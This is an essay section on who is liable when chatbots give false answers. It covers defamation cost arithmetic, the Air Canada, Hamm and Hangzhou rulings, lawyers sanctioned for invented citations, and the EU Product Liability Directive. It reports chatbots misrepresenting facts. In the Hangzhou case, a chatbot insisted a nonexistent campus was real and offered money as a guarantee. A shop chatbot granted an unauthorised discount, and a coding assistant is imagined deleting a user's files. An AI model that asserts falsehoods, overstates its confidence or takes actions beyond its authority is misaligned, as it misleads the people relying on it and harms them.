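Suppose a correct answer about a little-known person is worth 1 cent to the developer, and one false answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint. If the developer can settle each complaint by adding a line to a filter for $5, a false answer costs it half a cent on average. Guessing is then profitable whenever the model has more than a one in three chance of being right. If each complaint instead leads to legal costs and compensation averaging $500, a false answer costs 50 cents on average, and guessing is profitable only when the chance of being right is above about 98%.

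| Average cost of a complaint | Average cost of a false answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5 cents | 33% |
| $50 | 5 cents | 83% |
| $500 | 50 cents | 98% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the size of the penalty matters more than the right to a correction. They also leave out victims who never complain, often because they don't know what a chatbot has told their employer or landlord.

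It would be better if models declined more often to answer questions about most private people. A stranger rarely needs a chatbot's guess about a private person, who could be badly hurt by it. Current models can show this restraint, as the two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates demonstrate.

The harm falls on people with a good reason to ask. A patient may want to know whether a surgeon has lost her licence, and a tenant whether a landlord has a conviction for fraud. The only public source may be one article in a local newspaper, and models recall facts with so little coverage badly. A developer could let the model answer such questions only from documents it has retrieved and links to, and have it decline when it finds none. The patient could then read the article and check that it concerns the right surgeon. The developer would still have to distinguish people who share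 a name, perhaps by requiring a second matching detail, such as a workplace, before the model attributes a crime to anyone.

### Verdicts

| Duty | Verdict on a false statement about a person |
|---|---|
| Take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate (GDPR) | Acts on the cause, if regulators require measures such as retrieval or abstention |
| Correct a false statement on request (GDPR) | Limits the harm if the developer uses a filter; acts on the cause of later answers if it changes the model or adds retrieval |
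| Erase personal data on request (GDPR) | Limits the harm, if the model then declines to answer instead of inventing something else |
| Disclose the data held and its sources (GDPR) | Only creates a record |
| Warn users that answers may be made up (EU taskforce) | Limits the harm, slightly |
| Match accuracy to the purpose (ICO) | Acts on the cause, if developers improve the model for factual uses or prevent those uses |
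| Validate scraped data before training (EDPB draft) | Does not apply as a duty while it is a draft; would act on the cause of copied errors, but hardly of invented ones |
| Pay damages for defamation (US) | Limits the harm, unless the expected cost leads the developer to make false accusations less likely |

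## Wrong answers that people relied on: who must check and who pays

Defamation law protects people from false statements about themselves. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about something else, such as a refund policy or a court case, needs a different legal claim and may be told that they should have checked the answer.

The deployer, the developer or the user could have caught the error. Courts have so far mostly put the burden on whoever could most easily have checked the fact. This is sensible in individual cases, but it puts little pressure on developers, who control many of the causes of such errors.

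### A refund policy that a chatbot got wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page, linked in the answer, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

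In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in total. (His sums contain two slips of C$10, both in the airline's favour, so by his own method the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on that information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

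The ruling is a fairly weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the error may have come from a scripted reply rather than a language model. Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, so his finding that it had not taken reasonable care rested, in effect, on the wrong answer alone.

The tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer could have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on contract terms that it failed to produce. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Low (2024) wondered whether such terms would hold up against a consumer.

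### Two doctors who were not specialists

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, took a similar view in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case, which a consumer association brought against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Aesthetify's chatbot told users that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither was. Aesthetify argued that it had given the chatbot only its own web texts, and that these did not contain the claim.

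The court treated the chatbot as the company's tool. After the association complained, Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question mentioned specialists and added a filter to block the German word for "specialist". The judges reasoned that the company could have done this before launch, since it did it so easily afterwards. They did not accept that consumers know to check a chatbot's answers. They left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes the error with a leading question.

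The association won an order against repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not have to find a patient who had lost money. However, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Aesthetify's remedy, a filter that blocks the word "specialist", was rather crude. Its website had advertised other doctors who really were specialists, and the filter also blocks true statements about them. A chatbot that looked up each doctor's qualifications would serve patients better.

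DLA Piper found no similar ruling in the United States. In California, AB 316 already bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### A university campus that did not exist

An airline knows its own refund policy, but the developer of a general chatbot can't check the chatbot's answers on every subject. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on what Chinese law requires of such a developer. Sixth Tone reported that the ruling was China's first on a developer's responsibility for a hallucination.

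*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a chatbot's false answer. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after he supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

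The court held that the offer did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, the company had not used the chatbot to make offers, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a promise generated at random. A shop's own chatbot is a harder case, because customers have more reason to think it can set prices. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who got an 80% discount code from a chatbot. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide whether the discount was binding.

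Liang's other claim was that the false information had harmed him. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault. It distinguished three duties:

- The provider must strictly screen for content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, calls this a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault if such content appears.
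- It must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and give specific warnings at the right moment when a question concerns someone's safety or property.
- It must use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate, such as retrieval.

Liang's claim failed on three grounds, any of which would have been enough. The court found the company not at fault, because a false answer about a nonexistent campus is not prohibited content and the company had used retrieval and placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. Liang had no evidence of a loss. The court also concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

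CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, points out that the result might differ if someone were injured or died. The court expected more of services for healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship.

According to CTILS, the court gave the company credit for completing the required security assessment and filing. This part of the reasoning is weak because China's pre-release tests mostly check for prohibited content. Passing them is poor evidence that a chatbot gives accurate information about universities.

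The duty to use the usual measures also does not correct faults that the whole industry shares. If every developer trains its models with scoring that rewards guessing, a company that does the same is following normal practice. The duty is more useful against companies that fall behind. Once most chatbots look up admissions information before answering, a developer whose chatbot relies on memory will find it harder to claim it took reasonable care.

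### Lawyers who did not check

When a lawyer files an invented citation, courts blame the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Later courts have often been harsher on lawyers who hid the problem. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had promptly admitted the problem.

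Other penalties vary widely. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 in sanctions on only two of them, sparing the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

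In a British case from autumn 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A ban on chatbots in the office would not have prevented this, because search engines now show AI answers to people who did not ask for them.

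Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth-quarter count was 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

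The decline may be smaller than it looks. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 690 in mid-December 2025. His latest total, minus the 2026 cases, is 944, so he must have added about 250 cases after that date, all but a few of them decided before it. Similar delays could account for much of the fall from 462 to 376.

These figures also do not give an error rate. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track all fake citations. Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without trouble, or how many invented cases judges miss.

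Case counts still give reason to doubt how much sanctions achieve. Vaquill counted 14 US cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October, although *Mata* had been notorious since 2023. More lawyers were using AI, so the risk per filing may have fallen. But if Charlotin is right about the recent decline, better technology has helped more than the threat of punishment has.

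Most of the US cases in Vaquill's count, 885 of 1,492, involved people representing themselves rather than lawyers. A lawyer can look up a citation in a professional database within a minute, but a tenant fighting an eviction may not have access to one and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

Specialised tools have not removed the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, often called the Stanford study, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions had an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer. The tools tested are now out of date, so these rates are historical. But in a 2026 appeal, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer still got into trouble after using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson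 Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw.

Courts are making the duty to check more explicit. UNC Law Library mentions a US state rule that requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Germany's Federal Court of Justice has warned that copying AI text into the grounds of an appeal can make the appeal inadmissible (BRAK's *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten*).

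The US rule requires two checks, and confirming that cited cases support the argument takes much longer than confirming that they exist. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and confirming that each one exists takes a minute, or half an hour in total. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 20 minutes, or ten hours in total. A busy lawyer is much more likely to do the first check than the second, so briefs will probably keep citing real cases for things they don't support after they have stopped citing invented ones.

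Sanctioning lawyers also puts little pressure on developers. In 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found the AI tool listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". If judges routinely required lawyers to name the tool, buyers could at least see which products appear repeatedly in these cases.

### Claims for injury in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold a developer responsible for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

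A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider who the product's users are and how they can be expected to use it. A wrong drug dose from an assistant sold to nurses would therefore be much stronger evidence of a defect than the same dose from a story generator.

Under the Directive, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant documents if the claimant presents a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Records that the AI Act requires could be useful as evidence, even where they did nothing to prevent the wrong answer.

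Only certain losses count, though:

| Person who relied on the answer | Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who took ten times the right dose | Physical injury | Yes, if the software was defective |
| User with a medically recognised psychological illness | Psychological injury | Yes, on the same condition |
| Home user whose private files a coding assistant deleted | Lost data | Yes, on the same condition |
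| Air passenger like Moffatt | Overpaid fare | No |
| Applicant like Liang, if he had missed the deadline | Lost opportunity | No |
| Client whose lawyer cited an invented case | Lost lawsuit | No |

The last three people might have a claim under national law, but not under the Directive, which does not cover purely financial losses.

Developers may also argue that a wrong answer is information, not a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper's health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The Directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. Courts have not yet decided how this applies to chatbots, but they could reasonably treat a chatbot that repeatedly gives made-up doses as defective, because its software generates the answers, whereas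 a columnist wrote the newspaper's tip.

DLA Piper reports lawsuits in the United States against AI companies over alleged mental health harms, mostly based on product liability. It also reports suits alleging that chatbots practised medicine or law without a licence. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. A court would still have to decide what the chatbot told each person and whether it caused the harm.

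### Would liability make developers fix the causes?

The best argument for liability is that it doesn't require anyone to know in advance why a model fails. A regulator trying to stop models from giving incorrect doses would have to choose between rules on training data, scoring and retrieval. A court can make the company pay and leave it to find the cheapest remedy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome this kind of accountability.

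Liability can give a company little reason to fix its chatbot when each customer's loss is small, because few customers sue. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers, who lose C$650 each, and five of them sue. At about C$812 per case, the airline pays roughly C$4,060 for mistakes that cost its customers C$650,000. If a proper fix costs C$20,000, the airline saves money by leaving the chatbot alone unless at least 25 passengers sue. Actions by consumer associations, like the one in Hamm, address this problem well because the potential fine doesn't depend on one customer's loss.

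It is harder to prove that carelessness caused a particular error when even a careful developer's model would make some errors. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 3,000 wrong doses in 100,000 answers, and a careful developer would have reduced this to 2,000. Carelessness caused 1,000 of the errors, but no patient can show which ones. The chance that it caused any given patient's wrong dose is one in three, so under a "more likely than not" standard all the patients lose. If a careful developer would have reduced the errors to 1,000, the chance rises to two in three, and they all win. A developer can therefore owe nothing for a moderate lapse but, for a slightly larger one, owe damages even for errors that care would not have prevented.

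Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer pays for all the harm its defective product causes. A judge of the Hangzhou court argued, in comments published with Song and Wu's article, that strict liability could hold back innovation while the technology is young. That worry is reasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong information about a campus, but less persuasive for one that people consult about medicines, where the harm from an error can far exceed what the developer would spend to prevent it.

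Courts disagree about how much disclaimers matter. The Hangzhou court treated prominent warnings as part of reasonable care, while the judges in Hamm did not accept that consumers distrust chatbots. In LG München I (2026), which concerned false claims about companies, another German court also rejected Google's argument that users could check its AI search summaries themselves, according to Schneier and Sanders. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to an injured person, although a clear warning may affect what safety people can expect.

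A developer can also respond by blocking all questions about medicines, as it might decline questions about little-known people, and courts rarely hear from the patients who got no answer.

Liability is most promising for chatbots that answer questions about a company's own business, because the company has the correct information, can test the obvious questions before launch, and can add retrieval without waiting for the developer to retrain the model. Liability is a much weaker remedy for the small financial losses that general chatbots cause, even when those losses add up to a large sum.

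### Verdicts

| Duty | Who must act | Verdict on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for a chatbot's statements about the company's own business (Moffatt, Hamm) | Deployer | Acts on the cause, if the company improves the chatbot's instructions or sources; limits the harm if it only adds a filter |
| Screen for unlawful content (Hangzhou) | Developer | Does not apply to ordinary factual errors |
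| Warn users (Hangzhou) | Developer | Limits the harm, slightly |
| Use the industry's usual technical measures (Hangzhou) | Developer | Acts on the cause, if the developer was behind its competitors; otherwise only creates a record |
| Verify citations before filing | Lawyer or other user | Limits the harm, if the user has the means to check |
| Compensate people injured by defective software (EU) | Developer or maker of the finished product | Acts on the cause, if the expected cost exceeds the cost of a fix; does not apply to purely financial losses |
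| Pay damages for dangerous medical advice (US suits) | Developer | Does not apply unless the claims succeed, though the threat may already encourage better testing |
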